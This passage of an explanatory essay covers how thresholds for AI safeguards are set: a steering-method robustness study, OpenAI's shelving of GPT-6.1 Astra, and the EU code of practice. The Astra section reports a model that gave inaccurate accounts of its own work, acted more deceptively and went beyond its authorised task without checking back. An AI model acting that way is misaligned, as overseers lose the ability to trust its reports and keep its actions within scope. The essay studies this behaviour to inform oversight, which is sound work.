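| Robustness | Under the worst stressor, the method keeps at least 80% of the probability it had without stress | brittle |

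The control gate also requires an accuracy gain of at least 5 points and sufficiently stable results. The stressors include giving the model a role, relabelling the answers and presenting the question in an unusual format.

In the main comparison, Ding and colleagues applied two steering methods, CAA and ITI, to four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with refusal as the desired behaviour. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA, the simpler method, passed the utility gate on all four models, and ITI failed it on all four. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, ITI lowered accuracy on unrelated tests by 11 points, whereas CAA did not lower it. But CAA was brittle on this model, because the probability of the desired answer fell from 77% to 51% under the worst stressor, or 66% of its earlier value.

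A safeguard judged burdensome may still be worth using in dangerous work, but one judged brittle can be harmful because people rely on it and it fails under difficult conditions.

Ding and colleagues used the worst stressor to decide whether a method passed or failed their robustness test, because averages hide a large loss under a single stressor. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI kept 97.6% of its effect on average across the stressors but only 65.3% under the worst one.

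But the gate has its own flaw, which is visible in the only combination that passed it. On Gemma-7B, CAA's probability fell from just 58% to 48%. The method counts as robust because it kept 83% of the earlier value, yet with two possible answers, 48% is slightly worse than chance. As with MLPerf's relative targets, a ratio is hard to interpret without the starting level. A weak method can pass because its probability has little room to fall, and only the control gate rules it out.

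The thresholds are not based on harm either. The researchers used results on separate development data to choose thresholds that seemed to divide acceptable methods from clearly unreliable ones, but they fixed them before the reported tests and applied them to every method. The accuracy scores on the behaviour tests all come in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions per test. With so few questions, a required gain of 5 points could easily arise by chance.

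The results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't carry over to agents. The gates would work for agents if the measurements were changed. A developer could check whether a safeguard reduces violations, how many legitimate tasks the agent abandons with the safeguard in place, and whether the reduction holds when tools fail and a deadline approaches.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

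OpenAI faced a version of this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with little human help. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

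Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done. Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Mint describes this as a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised acts. A benchmark of completed tasks could well have favoured the model.

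The press reports give no numerical limit. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't name. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these accounts how large the difference was, how many runs it came from, or whether the limit was a fixed level or the previous model's score. If it was the previous score, the limit could drift from one release to the next, as it can with medical devices.

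The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's internal limit has some effect on what it releases. The company gave up a planned release the day before its annual developer conference because of behaviour in tests, before the model had harmed any customer.

In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions better documents and more efficient work on difficult tasks, but gives no results on scope or honest reporting, the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Seven weeks is enough time to correct a model's training or to change the standard it has to meet. Publishing both models' results on the same two evaluations would show which happened.

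### Who writes the limits

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to write such limits down in advance. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks including loss of control over a model.

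For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may also consider how it tends to behave. At least one tier has to lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer explains how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to act, for instance by restricting the model or not releasing it.

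The code gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a developer decides that a model may exceed its authorised target in at most 1% of runs of a certain test. With a safety factor of four, the upper confidence limit on that rate has to be below 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 runs without a violation. A factor of four is defensible here because renaming a tool alone made some models in PropensityBench break the rule almost four times as often.

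One objection is that the developer sets the limit, runs the test and can revise both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows how much one company decides. OpenAI defined the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own Preparedness Framework, judged on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and chose the stronger safeguards the level requires. Levy and Perl's proposal for brakes would have a public authority set the limit.

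Developers can reply that a fixed limit of 1% means something only with an agreed test, and no such test exists for agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI's test and AISI's rank the same two models in opposite order. A number in law would be tied to one of today's tests, and developers could train their models to pass it without making them safer elsewhere. OpenAI defines "Critical" in words for a similar reason, since a description can outlast any particular benchmark. The definition describes a model that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

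The reply is a good argument for changing the tests as models change, but a poor one for waiting until the results are in to set the limit. Before each round of testing, a developer can state which acts it bans outright, which test it will use, how many runs it will do and what result will stop the release, and it can revise all of this before the next model. An authority could also fix the list of banned acts without choosing a benchmark, since breaking into another company's systems is unacceptable at any measured rate.

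Under the EU code, developers may revise their frameworks but must explain the changes to the AI Office. These explanations could reveal that a company had loosened a limit after a model failed a test and before its release, but only if the original limit was specific enough to compare with the new one.
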